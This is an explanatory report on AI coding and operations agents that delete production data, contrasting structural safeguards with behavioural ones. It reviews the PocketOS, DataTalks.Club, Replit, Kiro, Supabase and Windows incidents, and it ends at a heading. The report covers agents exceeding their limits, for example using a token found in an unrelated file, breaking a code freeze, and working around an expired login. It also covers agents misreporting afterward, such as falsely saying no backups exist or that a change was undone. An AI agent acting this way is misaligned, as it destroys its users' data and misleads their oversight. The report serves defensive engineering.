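# Preventing production damage by AI agents that hold credentials: structural and behavioural safeguards

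## What structural and behavioural safeguards are

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, carries them out through tools, and acts on the results. Companies use agents to write code, investigate outages and manage cloud accounts. Much of that work needs a credential, which is a password, key or token that makes a computer system accept a request. An agent that holds a credential can change production, the live systems and data that real users depend on. Some agents have deleted production data during ordinary work, as one did at the software company PocketOS.

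A structural safeguard is a limit outside the model that applies regardless of what the model decides, such as a credential without delete permission. A behavioural safeguard, such as an instruction or training, makes the model less likely to choose a harmful action.

### One request, from instruction to deletion

Suppose a developer types "remove the old test database for the billing project". The sentence goes first to the harness, the software that gives the model tools, passes on its requests and returns the results. (United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) uses the word slightly more broadly, to include the configuration through which a model receives context and resumes work.) The harness combines the developer's sentence with other text, typically a system prompt with standing instructions, a file of project rules and a description of each tool.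 The model reads all of this and produces more text, which OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* describes as either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as running a shell command. After each tool call, the harness adds the result to the prompt and queries the model again, until the model produces a message for the user.

The model might begin by requesting a list of databases and get back "billing-test" and "billing-old". It then requests a command that deletes "billing-old". The harness runs the command, and a command-line program finds a token in a configuration file and sends it with the request to the cloud provider. The provider confirms that the token is genuine and carries permission to delete databases, then deletes the database.

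The provider never saw the developer's sentence, so it could not tell a test database from the one behind every customer's invoices, or a careful choice from a guess. Microsoft writes in an undated post about its Azure SRE Agent, which investigates and repairs cloud systems, that at this layer "a hallucinated command and an injected one are the same command". An injected command is one that an attacker planted in something the agent read. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, draws the traditional security engineer's conclusion that the model is an "untrusted code generator" and that something must validate its output before anything runs.

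### A test for sorting safeguards

Other writers draw the same distinction in different terms. *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) separates "intrinsic" guardrails, which shape what a model is disposed to do, from "external" ones, which limit what the agent is able to do. *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* (Ng, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses "structural" for measures such as network isolation and sandboxes (isolated places to run code), which hold "regardless of model behavior". Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, divides the risk into how likely a failure is, which better training has been reducing, and how much damage it could do, which grows as agents get more access. Engineers call everything that one action or credential can damage its blast radius. Behavioural safeguards reduce the likelihood of a failure, while structural ones mostly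 limit the blast radius.

A safeguard is usually structural if it would still stop the worst action the model's tools allow, even if the model chose that action. This test deliberately ignores how likely the model is to choose it, because behavioural safeguards exist to lower that likelihood.

| Measure | What happens if the model chooses the worst action available | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Rule in the system prompt | Nothing; the model has already gone against it | Behavioural |
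| Project rules file | Nothing, for the same reason | Behavioural |
| Safety training | Nothing; it has failed by assumption | Behavioural |
| Scoped token (one with limited permissions) | The provider refuses anything outside the scope; harm inside the scope goes through | Structural |
| Network block | Requests to blocked addresses never arrive; permitted addresses stay exposed | Structural |
| Command denylist | Listed commands fail; a script with the same effect may run | Structural, with holes |
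| Human approval | The action stops if the person notices the problem | Between |
| Reviewing model | The action stops if the second model judges it correctly | Between |
| Soft delete (the owner can undo a deletion for a set period) | The deletion runs, but the owner can reverse it, unless the agent can also purge the data | Structural |
| Separate backup | The data goes, but a copy survives if no credential within the agent's reach can touch it | Structural |

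The measures in the last two rows fit the question only loosely, because they make the loss recoverable but don't stop the action that causes it. For data, recovery is nearly as good as prevention, but it does little for customers who cannot use the service in the meantime.

A project rules file looks like configuration, and Claude Code and Cursor, two widely used coding agents, both read such files. However, *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) points out that only the model's own compliance enforces the rules, and compares this to asking the agent to promise to behave. An agent can also lose the rules when its context, the limited amount of text a model can work from at once, overflows. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) reports an engineer's account of an agent that started several thousand sub-agents, whose contexts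 overflowed. They lost their instructions and deleted the user's home directory. This is one person's recollection, but the mechanism is not unusual.

Human approval and the reviewing model are both gates, which are checks between the agent's request and its execution. A gate is outside the agent, so the model cannot skip it merely by deciding to. A gate can still let a bad action through, because people approve things out of habit and a reviewing model can recognise a dangerous command but misjudge whether the user consented to it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that this misjudgement is the usual cause of its reviewing model's misses. A gate's position is therefore structural, but its decisions depend on the judgement of a person or a model. The literature does not classify these measures consistently. Hyland-Wood and colleagues place learned classifiers under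 intrinsic guardrails, while Ng and colleagues count them among the mechanisms of the harness.

A structural safeguard must be out of the agent's reach as well as outside the model. If a block on deletion is in a settings file that the agent can edit, the block is not structural, because the agent could remove it and then delete data.

### Four principles from 1975, and a confused compiler

None of these ideas is new to computer security. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out eight design principles. Universities still teach them, and *Principles* (Levchenko, 2017) reprints the relevant page for a security course. Four of the eight matter most for agents.

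Least privilege means giving each user or program only the permissions its task needs, which limits the damage from an accident. Complete mediation means checking every access to every object. Under fail-safe defaults, the system refuses access unless someone has expressly permitted it. Separation of privilege means requiring two separately held keys instead of one, as with a bank's safe-deposit box, so that no single mistake or deception is enough to gain access.

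The denylist in the table has gaps because it breaks the third principle and permits anything its author did not think to block. Human approval is an attempt to apply the fourth principle, and it works only while the agent cannot approve its own actions.

The other two principles, least privilege and complete mediation, become harder to apply when a model decides how to reach a goal. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, observe that a user usually states a goal and the agent selects the operations as it works. Different ways of reaching the same goal need different permissions, so the smallest sufficient set may be unknown when the credential has to be issued. Complete mediation is harder because one action can have effects across several tools and outside services. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (2026) identifies incomplete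 coverage as the main potential weakness in the safeguards of agent projects, where a project guards one route to the shell or file system but leaves another, equally powerful route less clearly bounded. Microsoft found such a gap in its own agent, where an action that one tool blocked was still available through another channel.

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) gives the field's standard example of misdirected authority. Tymshare, a timesharing company, ran a compiler that had permission to write files in its own directory so that it could store usage statistics there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. Users could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the billing file. Because the compiler was allowed to write in that directory, the operating system let it overwrite the records.

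Every check passed. Hardy attributed the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources, its own and the user's, with no way to specify which it was using for a given write. His remedy was the capability, a token that both identifies one file and authorises writing to it. To have the compiler write to the billing file, the user would have had to supply a capability for that file, which the user did not have.

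An agent with credentials is in much the same position as the compiler. Its authority comes from the tokens it can reach, while its instructions come from the user and, in effect, from every file and web page it reads. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that engineers can repair a classical confused deputy but that language models are "inherently confusable", because they process instructions and data alike as text to continue. It recommends safeguards that contain no language model and that limit what the system can do. The post is about attackers, but as in Hardy's story, an agent can apply the wrong authority to a request without anyone intending harm.

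### The case for structural limits

The argument for structural safeguards is that they do not depend on the model understanding the situation. Li and Zhao (2026) argue in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* that a model can learn to recognise harmful text because the harm is in the words, but training on commands cannot teach it whether an action exceeds the authority the user granted. The command that deletes user 7731 reads the same whether or not the deletion is within that authority. The check therefore has to be made where there is a record of what the user authorised.

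In one study they cite, a model that its developers had trained to reject injected instructions still carried out such deletions in 78% of attacks, because the requests lacked the wording it had learned to refuse. The base model, without this training, refused the example they give. In ordinary use, with no attacker, agents used only the minimum necessary privileges throughout in under 15% of requests. This is partly because narrow tools require the agent to specify a folder or an account, while broad tools require little or no input and so are easier to call.

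The theoretical claim is probably too strong, because a harness can give the model the missing information by writing the grant into the prompt. But the prompt can't force the model to stay within the grant, and that weaker point is enough for most of what Li and Zhao want.

Microsoft reaches a similar position from a year of running an agent in production. Its post describes four failures, none involving an attacker. When a GitHub token expired during an early test, the agent read the harness's source code, rebuilt the login procedure, asked a researcher to complete the login and saved the new tokens for reuse. Lacking a tool to read images, it sent a screenshot to a free text-recognition service on the public internet. It copied a customer's secret into its memory, with a note never to use it. It also shut down and released a virtual machine after finishing only three of five required safety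 checks. The logging service had become unavailable, and the agent relied on its memory of a similar case that had turned out fine.

The company concluded that an agent will eventually take any action its environment permits, and so "the environment is the policy". It moved model-written code into small virtual machines and kept the real credentials outside them, where a proxy adds them to approved requests. By this reasoning, better models make mistakes less often but don't reduce the damage a mistake can do.

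That argument depends heavily on the word "eventually", but Microsoft gives no rates. Someone deciding how much inconvenience to accept would want to know whether it means every week or once in ten years. Even a low rate, though, could ruin a company with one production database and no backup.

### The case for better judgement

In the fourth failure, the agent's job was to shut down virtual machines, and it had the permission it needed. Microsoft calls this the right authority and the wrong action. Without that permission, the agent could not have done its job. A gate that required five recorded passes would have caught the mistake, but someone would have had to write it for that operation beforehand. Microsoft acknowledges in the same post that "no policy can classify" restarting or releasing a machine "from the command alone", because the same command is routine on a disposable machine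 and catastrophic on a critical one.

The main argument for behavioural safeguards is that a fixed rule that checks only the command cannot distinguish a wanted deletion from an unwanted one. Wang and colleagues give the example of an instruction to delete all temporary files in a project directory. Whether that is safe depends on how the project uses those files, which a list of forbidden operations cannot capture. They conclude that people should stay involved, not that models deserve more trust, but their argument against fixed rules could support either conclusion. *AC4A* (2026), which proposes a permission system for agents, acknowledges that access control can keep actions within the permissions granted but cannot ensure that they are the correct actions.

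Some results that seem to strongly favour structural safeguards come from settings where harmful actions are easy to tell from legitimate ones. Hyland-Wood and colleagues simulated a town of agents in which a rule blocked crimes before they took effect, and crime fell to zero in all 18 runs under the strict rule. They had designed the enforcement protocol themselves, though they also registered their studies in advance and published the data. More importantly, crimes in the town, such as theft and arson, had their own tools, so a rule could refuse them by name. Deleting a database is sometimes harmful and sometimes routine, so a rule that refused every deletion would also block legitimate work.

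Tight limits also make agents less useful, which can create new risks. *MetaPermit* (2026) argues that permissions written in advance fail when a task needs something nobody anticipated. Anthropic describes sandboxing as safe but laborious, since each new capability needs configuring and anything that requires network access breaks the isolation. Some users tired of clicking "approve" use a Claude Code setting that turns off every permission prompt. A model's good judgement can still prevent damage after users have switched off such limits.

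Much of the disagreement is about how fully an owner can describe a task before it starts. Li and Zhao are confident in external enforcement, but they list as an open problem how to express the authority granted for open-ended work. An agent that copies one folder to another each night needs a grant only a few lines long, and a token can encode nearly all of it. Nobody can write the grant in advance for an agent told to "get our cloud bill down", and the savings may well come from deleting things.

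## How permissions, reasoning and execution combine to cause damage

An agent usually damages production by mistake only when it holds a powerful enough credential, is wrong about what it is changing, and sends its request to a system that carries it out immediately. If any one of these conditions is missing, the data normally survives. Four incidents between July 2025 and April 2026 fit this pattern, although the people involved disagree about where the fault lay.

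### PocketOS: a token in an unrelated file

On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which sells software that car-rental firms and similar businesses use for bookings, payments and vehicle tracking. The agent was Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and the database was on Railway, a cloud provider. The public AI Incident Database has a short entry on the case. The fullest account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by the company's founder, Jer Crane.

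By Crane's account, the agent was doing a routine task in staging when it ran into a credential mismatch. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a Railway volume, the virtual disk where a service keeps its data. This required a token, so the agent searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web addresses for PocketOS's services, and did not know that it could also delete volumes. The agent used it in a single web request that specified the volumeDelete operation and a volume's identifier. Railway accepted the token and deleted the volume without asking for confirmation, and the whole incident took nine seconds.

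The volume held the production data, and the backups that Crane could see disappeared with it. The newest copy he could find was three months old. The next morning, a Saturday, customers arrived to collect rental cars, and the firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

The permission and the command are clear enough from this, but the mistaken inference is harder to establish because the main evidence for it is the "confession" in Crane's title. When Crane asked why it had deleted the volume, the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion "would be scoped to staging only" and had not checked. It then listed the rules it had broken.

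The agent wrote that reply after the deletion. With the deletion, the rules and the user's question in its context, a model is likely to produce an apology that connects them, whatever produced the original command. Crane could confirm that the rules quoted in the reply were consistent with Cursor's published wording and PocketOS's own project rules, but nobody can confirm the guess it described. Futurism also cautioned that Crane's account relies heavily on the AI's self-diagnosis and so is not fully reliable. The request itself and the token's permissions are much better evidence, though they explain only how the deletion succeeded, not why the agent attempted it.

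The agent had at least two written rules. One, in capitals and with an expletive, was never to guess. The other prohibited "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user asked for them. Git is a program that tracks versions of code, so the second rule, read literally, did not cover the agent's request to a cloud provider. Crane counts the rules as safeguards that failed, but that may be accurate only for the first.

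Crane faults Cursor for advertising guardrails against destructive commands when those guardrails did not work, and Railway for an API (the interface through which programs send it requests) that deletes a production volume on a single call. He considers Railway's failures arguably worse because they are part of its architecture and affect every customer. In *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026), Tom's Hardware noted that it had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic about their part.

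Mahmoud Abdelwahab gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Crane writes that every Railway token is in effect all-powerful. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed and that this one had the widest access available, but concedes that the set-up process did not make the choice obvious and that the easiest route produced too much access. If Abdelwahab is right, Crane was wrong that Railway offered only all-powerful tokens, but its set-up process did lead a customer to create one.

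The accounts agree on the facts of the deletion itself. A user who deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, whereas the same deletion through the API took effect immediately. Abdelwahab describes the route the agent took as a legacy endpoint, but writes in the same post that customers' deployment scripts had always relied on the API working this way, so it was still in normal use.

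They differed most about the backups. Crane wrote his post more than 30 hours after the deletion, when PocketOS was running on its three-month-old copy and Railway could not tell him whether it could recover anything newer. Railway then recovered the data. According to Abdelwahab, the deletion had made the backups look unavailable in the interface, and Railway also keeps offsite copies in case of disaster. Crane announced the recovery in a message that Tom's Hardware dates to 27 April. Good Morning America (2026) reported that both he and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, said the restoration took 30 minutes once they were in touch. Crane had alerted Cooper publicly within ten minutes and quotes a reply, so the 30 minutes presumably started with a later, direct conversation. Anyone who reads only the first post will overestimate how much data was permanently lost, although the weekend's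 disruption was real.

The simplest way for PocketOS to prevent all this would have been to keep the token out of any file the agent could read. A narrower token might not have been enough. The ones Abdelwahab describes for scripts limit access by workspace, project or environment, so a token for managing production web addresses might still have been able to delete production volumes. Crane says he would never have stored the token had he known its power. An undo period on the API, which Railway has since added, would have protected the data even with the token in a readable file.

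### DataTalks.Club: the wrong state file

The second incident depends on how Terraform works. Terraform is a program for managing cloud resources such as databases and networks. An engineer writes files describing the resources that should exist, and Terraform creates, changes or deletes real ones to match. To do this, it keeps a state file listing the real resources it manages. The command `terraform plan` compares the engineer's files with this list and shows the changes needed, `terraform apply` makes them, and `terraform destroy` deletes everything on the list. Terraform normally asks the user to type "yes" before it deletes anything, but an auto-approve option skips this step.

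The same destroy command can therefore remove a few test servers or an entire company's systems, depending on which state file is in use.

*How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, by Alexey Grigorev (writing as alexeyondata), describes an incident on the night of 26 February 2026. Grigorev runs courses through DataTalks.Club, whose platform held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries. He was using Claude Code to help move another website to Amazon Web Services (AWS). To save perhaps $5 to $10 a month, he added the new site to the Terraform set-up that already managed the course platform, overruling Claude's advice to keep the two separate.

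Grigorev had recently changed computers, and the state file was still on the old one. When Claude ran the plan and apply commands, Terraform had no record of any existing resources and began to create everything again. Grigorev noticed the long list of new resources, asked about it and cancelled the operation, but Terraform had already created some duplicates. He told Claude to identify the duplicates with Amazon's command-line tool and delete only those. Meanwhile, he fetched an archive of the old Terraform folder, including its state file, and pointed Claude to it so that Claude could compare the two sets of resources.

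Claude unpacked the archive and replaced the current state file with the older one, which listed the whole course platform. Grigorev did not notice. Claude then said that it could not finish the job the first way and would run `terraform destroy`, because Terraform had created the resources and removing them through Terraform would be cleaner. Grigorev thought this sounded logical and let it continue. The command deleted the network, the load balancers, the servers and the database, along with the database's automated snapshots (saved copies).

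The agent's reasoning is better documented here than at PocketOS because the agent stated its reason before the command ran. It was right that Terraform had created the duplicates, but it wrongly assumed that the state file now in the folder listed only them.

A person was watching throughout and had already stopped one mistake that evening, because he saw a list of resources that made no sense. Before the second mistake, he saw only a reason that sounded sensible. He did not know that the file listing the resources Terraform was about to delete had changed. Speed was part of the problem at PocketOS, but here he had time to object.

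Grigorev writes that the incident was his fault and that he relied too much on the agent and on backups he had never fully tested. He upgraded his AWS support plan to get a faster response, and the 10% in his title refers to that upgrade. AWS support found a snapshot that was not visible in his console and restored it exactly 24 hours after the deletion. One table alone held 1,943,200 rows.

Grigorev mentions no standing written rule against destructive commands. His closest instruction was to remove only the duplicates, and Claude's plan was meant to follow it. If the new site had had a separate AWS account, with a credential that worked only there, the destroy command could not have affected the course platform, whichever state file it used. Deletion protection on the database would have been quicker to set up and would probably have saved the data, but Grigorev points out that someone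 with the right access can switch it off from the command line.

### Replit and SaaStr: a freeze set only in words

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an app with Replit, a service that writes and runs software from plain-language requests. He had called a "code and action freeze", meaning nothing was to change. The project file replit.md also contained instructions for the agent to make no changes without explicit permission and to show every proposed change first. The agent still ran `npm run db:push` and emptied the live database. Fortune reported that the lost data covered more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

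The command runs a script that the project defines. By convention, a script with this name alters a database's tables to match the definitions in the code, and it can discard data that no longer fits. Developers routinely run such scripts on test databases. But heise's *Artificial intelligence* reports that Replit was then using the same database for preview, testing and production. An ordinary development command therefore reached live data.

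The agent wrote to Lemkin that it had panicked and that the database had "appeared empty". The remark about the database suggests a plausible mistake, treating a query that returned nothing as proof that there was nothing to lose. Panic is an explanation a person would give, and it explains very little about a program.

Another reason to distrust such statements is that the agent was also wrong about simple facts. It told Lemkin that he could not roll the database back and that no automatic backups existed. Both claims were false, and he recovered the data. These claims were easier to test than an explanation of what a model was "thinking". Had Lemkin believed them, he might have given up on data that was still there. He told Fortune that, knowing what he now knew, he would have challenged the agent instead of relying on it.

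This is the clearest failure of written rules among the four incidents. The freeze banned every change, so the agent could have obeyed it without correctly identifying the database. Nothing in Replit appears to have enforced the freeze. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said afterwards that the company was working on a mode that would let users plan with the agent without putting their code at risk.

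Masad did not dispute the basic facts. He called the deletion "Unacceptable and should never be possible" and said Replit had already begun to separate development and production databases. That change alone would have confined the command to test data. However, according to heise, Lemkin later explained that the data was real but the app was a demonstration, and he put his loss at about 100 hours of work. Replit was to compensate him. He concluded that anyone using an agent should know exactly what data it can touch, because it will touch that data.

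### Amazon's Kiro: a role, an agent and two explanations

Much less is known about the fourth incident, because the published accounts include neither the command nor a log. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that a system used by AWS customers had been down for 13 hours in mid-December 2025. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises the report, in which four people familiar with the matter said that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make certain changes, and that Kiro had judged it best to "delete and recreate the environment".

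According to the same report, AWS treated its AI tools as extensions of the engineers using them and gave them the same permissions. In this case, the engineers did not need the second person's approval that such changes normally require.

Amazon published a rebuttal the day after the article. The company attributed the interruption to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI", and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual change. The interruption affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to see what they spend on AWS, in one region. Amazon received no customer inquiries about it. The company told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected", and that Kiro asks for authorisation before acting by default. It also called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence.

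Both explanations could be true. A misconfigured role (a named set of permissions that a person or program can take on) explains why the deletion went through, but not why anyone or anything chose to delete a working environment. Amazon does not deny in its rebuttal that Kiro made that choice. Amazon is right that an engineer with the same role could have typed the same command, but on whether an engineer would have, it offers only its statement that it had seen no evidence of mistakes being more common with AI tools. A correctly limited role would have stopped the deletion under either explanation, so it is the preferable change. Amazon's remedies included mandatory peer review for production access, which addresses the missing second approval that the newspaper's sources described.

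The two sides also disagree about a second outage. A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that there had been at least two outages, which were "small but entirely foreseeable". The second reportedly involved Amazon Q Developer. Amazon first replied that the second incident had not affected a customer-facing AWS service. Its later rebuttal said the claim that a second event had affected AWS was "entirely false". Both replies could be true if the incident happened in an Amazon system outside AWS, but Amazon has not said which system was involved.

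The argument resumed in March 2026. According to Fortune (2026), internal Amazon documents seen by CNBC and the Financial Times originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a trend of incidents. CNBC reported that someone deleted the reference before the meeting for which Amazon had prepared the document. Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI and that its cause was unrelated to AI. The reporting does not establish whether the deletion was a correction or a concealment.

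### Two incidents from the second half of 2026

These accidents still happen with newer models. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) describes a July case from a developer's Reddit post. The developer had connected Claude Opus 5 directly to a personal website's live Supabase database and allowed it to run commands and fix problems on its own.

The website used Prisma, a tool that records each change to a database's structure in a file called a migration. Prisma can work out what structure a set of migrations would produce by replaying them in a "shadow" database, which it wipes first. The agent ran `prisma migrate diff`, a command that compares two versions of a structure, and gave the live database's address as that of the shadow database. Prisma wiped the live database and started rebuilding it from an outdated set of migrations. The reset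 erased the data in all 22 tables, including users, reviews and nearly 130 entries about software tools. Two tables were missing after the reset because the old migrations did not include them.

A reviewer skimming the command could easily have approved it, because the word "diff" does not suggest deletion and the danger lay in one address supplied as an option.

After the reset, the agent wrote that it had to stop and check for damage, then told the developer that it had destroyed the database. Abdelwahab claims in a post that agents tend to keep going after a mistake and sometimes make things worse. This agent reported the damage promptly, which helped the developer but could not bring the tables back. Part of the data was restored from backups and other sources, and the developer had to rebuild and refill the site. Running the comparison on a disposable database, with a credential that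 worked nowhere else, would have prevented the loss. Antipov names no written rule that the agent broke.

The September case involved files on a Windows computer and no cloud credential. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* says that the agent was rebuilding a testing environment as part of repairs to software for analysing historical stock-options data. The environment contained junctions, which look like ordinary folders but point to files kept elsewhere. The agent treated them as real folders, followed them into the live working files and deleted about 48,000 of those. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*, on which the SC Media item is based, names the agent as Claude Code and says the deletion took 103 seconds, though its headline includes the word "allegedly".

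The damage extended to the project's Git repository, which had no remote copy, so the file history was unrecoverable. The agent's only authority was access to files on the developer's machine. Running it in a sandbox with a copy of the test environment and no access to the live folders would have contained the mistake. The evidence for this case and the Supabase one is thinner than for PocketOS or DataTalks.Club, where the people who ran the systems published long first-hand accounts.

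### The same pattern in six incidents

| Incident | Permission | Mistaken inference | What ran at once | Written rules already in place | Single change that would have prevented the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS, April 2026 | Token with access to the whole Railway account | The deletion would affect only staging (from the agent's later text) | One volumeDelete request | Never guess; no destructive git commands unless asked | Keep the token out of files the agent can read |
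| DataTalks.Club, February 2026 | AWS access that included the course platform | The state file listed only duplicates | `terraform destroy` | No standing rule reported; an instruction to delete only duplicates | A separate AWS account and credential for the new site |
| Replit and SaaStr, July 2025 | One database for development and production | The database was empty (from the agent's messages) | `npm run db:push` | Code freeze; no changes without permission | A separate development database |
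| Amazon's Kiro, December 2025 | Role broader than intended | Unknown; reportedly that rebuilding was the best fix | Deletion of an environment; exact command unpublished | None reported; second approval was the norm but did not apply | A role that could not delete the environment |
| Supabase website, July 2026 | Direct access to the live database | The live database could serve as a disposable one | `prisma migrate diff` | None reported | A disposable database with its own credential |
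| Windows files, September 2026 | Access to the live working files | Links were ordinary folders | Deletion of folder contents | None reported | A sandbox with no path to live files |

In five of the six cases, all except Kiro, the agent apparently misidentified what it was acting on. It mistook a production volume for a staging one, or a live database for a scratch copy. The commands were valid and worked as documented. A rule such as "never delete production data" therefore offers limited protection, because an agent that has misidentified the data can follow the rule as it understands it and still delete production data. At Replit, the rule was broad enough to apply even if the agent misidentified the data, but the agent broke it. Crane's post mentions a similar case from December 2025, in which a Cursor user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" and the agent acknowledged the instruction, then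 ran more commands. A Cursor employee attributed that to a bug in the mode meant to restrain the agent.

The inferences also have little in common except that each was wrong about a target. It would have been hard to write warnings in advance about a swapped state file, a shadow-database option and a Windows junction. The permissions are much more alike, because in each case the agent could reach something valuable that its task did not require it to change. An owner can check for such access before any mistake happens.

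Every entry in the last column is a structural safeguard, partly because the column lists only single changes that would certainly have prevented the loss. A clearer instruction or a better model might also have worked, but nobody can promise that. At DataTalks.Club, the agent advised keeping the two sites separate, and the user decided against it; following that advice might well have avoided the accident. Hindsight also favours structural safeguards, since paying $5 to $10 a month for a separate account seems an obvious choice after the database has been lost.

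### Headlines and misattributed deletions

These incidents are public because something went badly wrong and someone chose to write about it. When a rule stops an agent from deleting a database, there is no comparable story to tell. The cases therefore show how such damage happens, but they are almost no evidence of how often it happens.

Some reports also get the basic cause wrong. In October 2026 the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet reported that a production company, Mastiff, had "let an AI agent into the server" and that the agent had deleted the edited second series of the reality show *The Challenge Sverige*. The story spread abroad under headlines such as Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*. It had the same elements as the PocketOS story, including an agent with too much access and a missing backup.

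*No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reports that the broadcaster, TV4, investigated and found that a person had deleted the series by mistake and that no AI was involved. TV4's programme director, Mia Lindqvist, also said that a backup had failed. TV4's inquiry into its own programme was not independent, but it provides more evidence than the original report did. The raw footage survived, but editors have to cut the series again, and its launch has moved from November to 2027.

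## Shaping what the agent decides: instructions, training and their limits

The agents at PocketOS and Replit were given written rules but still deleted live data. Such rules are still the easiest safeguard for an owner to add. An owner can also make the agent plan before it acts, choose a model that tends to stop and ask, and rely on the developer's existing training of the model. Such measures greatly reduced harmful actions in some studies, but they fail in different ways.

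### How rules reach the model, and how they fail

A system prompt usually comes from the company that built the harness and applies to every session. A project rules file comes from the project's owner and covers one codebase. The model receives both as text, and its training makes it likely, but not certain, to follow them.

Agents sometimes break clear rules. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) reports 547 safety failures, confirmed by hand, from a search of 16,586 GitHub issue reports about widely used models and coding tools. Broken constraints and destructive operations were among the main types. In one report, a developer asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to patch a live deployment and wrote "Do NOT modify any existing code, only ADD new code." The agent changed a configuration file, and the system failed to start. It then falsely told the developer that it had undone the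 change. Such reports don't give a failure rate, but they show that the Replit incident was not isolated.

Other rules, such as PocketOS's rule against destructive git commands, fail because they are too narrow. A rule that describes an effect, such as "do not delete or overwrite data you did not create", covers more than a list of commands. But the agent can apply it only if it predicts what its command will do. The agent that wiped the Supabase website may not have classed its "diff" command as a deletion.

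An agent can also lose a rule during a long session. When the conversation approaches the model's context limit, many harnesses replace the older part with a summary. The summary will probably keep the goal and the latest error, which the agent needs to continue the task, but it may omit a remark from three hours earlier, such as "ask me before you delete anything". If the harness reinserts the system prompt or rules file after each summary, a rule written there is safer than one the user only typed into the conversation. Sub-agents may lack a rule from the start, since they know only what the harness and the parent agent pass on. The engineer's story of sub-agents that lost their instructions and deleted a home directory is an extreme case. The benchmarks of ordinary work described below start each run afresh on one task, so they are poorly suited to measuring how often rules are lost in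 these ways.

Users often learn what an agent intended only after it has acted. Plan-first modes address this by letting the agent read and investigate but requiring it to present a plan and get approval before it changes anything. Until approval, this restriction is structural if the harness withholds the tools for writing files and running commands, but it is only another instruction if the model is merely told to wait.

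A plan also repeats any mistake the agent has already made. Claude's plan at DataTalks.Club sounded logical to Grigorev, but he needed to see a list of the resources it would delete. Approval usually covers only the plan as written, and an agent that meets an unexpected error halfway through may improvise steps the user has not approved.

### When the request leaves the target open

People making a request rarely name the exact resource when they think only one could be meant. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured what agents do with such requests, using 69 routine operations tasks such as deleting stale branches, rolling back a release and silencing an alert. Each task was based on a documented incident, a known vulnerability or the behaviour of a real tool. Within each task, the environment and the one correct action stayed the same, and only the wording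 of the request changed.

The wording varied in three respects: how clearly it stated the intended action (four levels), how precisely it identified the target (four levels), and whether a mistake would stay contained or spread to a shared or production system (two levels). This gave 32 versions of each task, for a total of 2,208 requests. Five combinations of harness and model attempted them in isolated containers, with confirmation prompts switched off. A script compared the environment before and after each run to check whether the agent had changed the wrong object or done more than the task needed.

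The agents overstepped in 27.0% to 46.3% of all runs, depending on the combination. They often stopped without changing anything, and in the runs where they did act, the range was 55.8% to 67.8%. The paper's abstract mistakenly gives this higher range as a share of all runs.

How clearly the request identified its target mattered more than anything else in the wording. When the target was fully identified, agents did the right thing and nothing more in 67.9% of the runs in which they acted. At the vaguest level, with references such as "the old one", that share fell to 8.6%, and agents changed the wrong object in 75.1% of those runs. Vagueness about the intended action did less harm, lowering the share of correct runs from 50.9% to 29.4%. An agent can often interpret a loosely worded request if only one object fits it, but it cannot deduce which of several old configurations the user meant.

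The overall rate depends partly on the mix of wordings tested, because at three of the four target levels the reference fits several objects and any agent that acts is guessing. The comparison between levels is more useful, but it is also discouraging, because even when the target was fully identified, agents exceeded the necessary scope in 31.4% of the runs in which they acted.

In Ji and colleagues' tests, wording that placed the task on a shared or production system barely changed the agents' behaviour. They acted in 64.0% of those runs, compared with 65.5% when the consequences were contained. The tests covered only these two levels of consequence, and a blunter warning might have worked better, but the result gives little support for instructing agents to take extra care in production.

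Models differed greatly in how often they asked a question instead of acting. Claude Haiku 4.5 asked in 38.3% of runs in the OpenCode harness and 44.5% in Claude Code, while DeepSeek-v4 asked in 1.7%. DeepSeek-v4 also completed the most tasks correctly (36.8%) and overstepped the most (46.3%), so a buyer who compared only completed tasks would have picked the configuration most likely to damage something. The harness also affected how often a model asked. OpenAI's Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs in OpenAI's own harness but in only 10.5% in OpenCode, where it more often ended with a plan or a dry run. Ji and colleagues suspect that a built-in tool for asking the user explains the difference, but they did not test this separately.

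### Steps that nobody asked for

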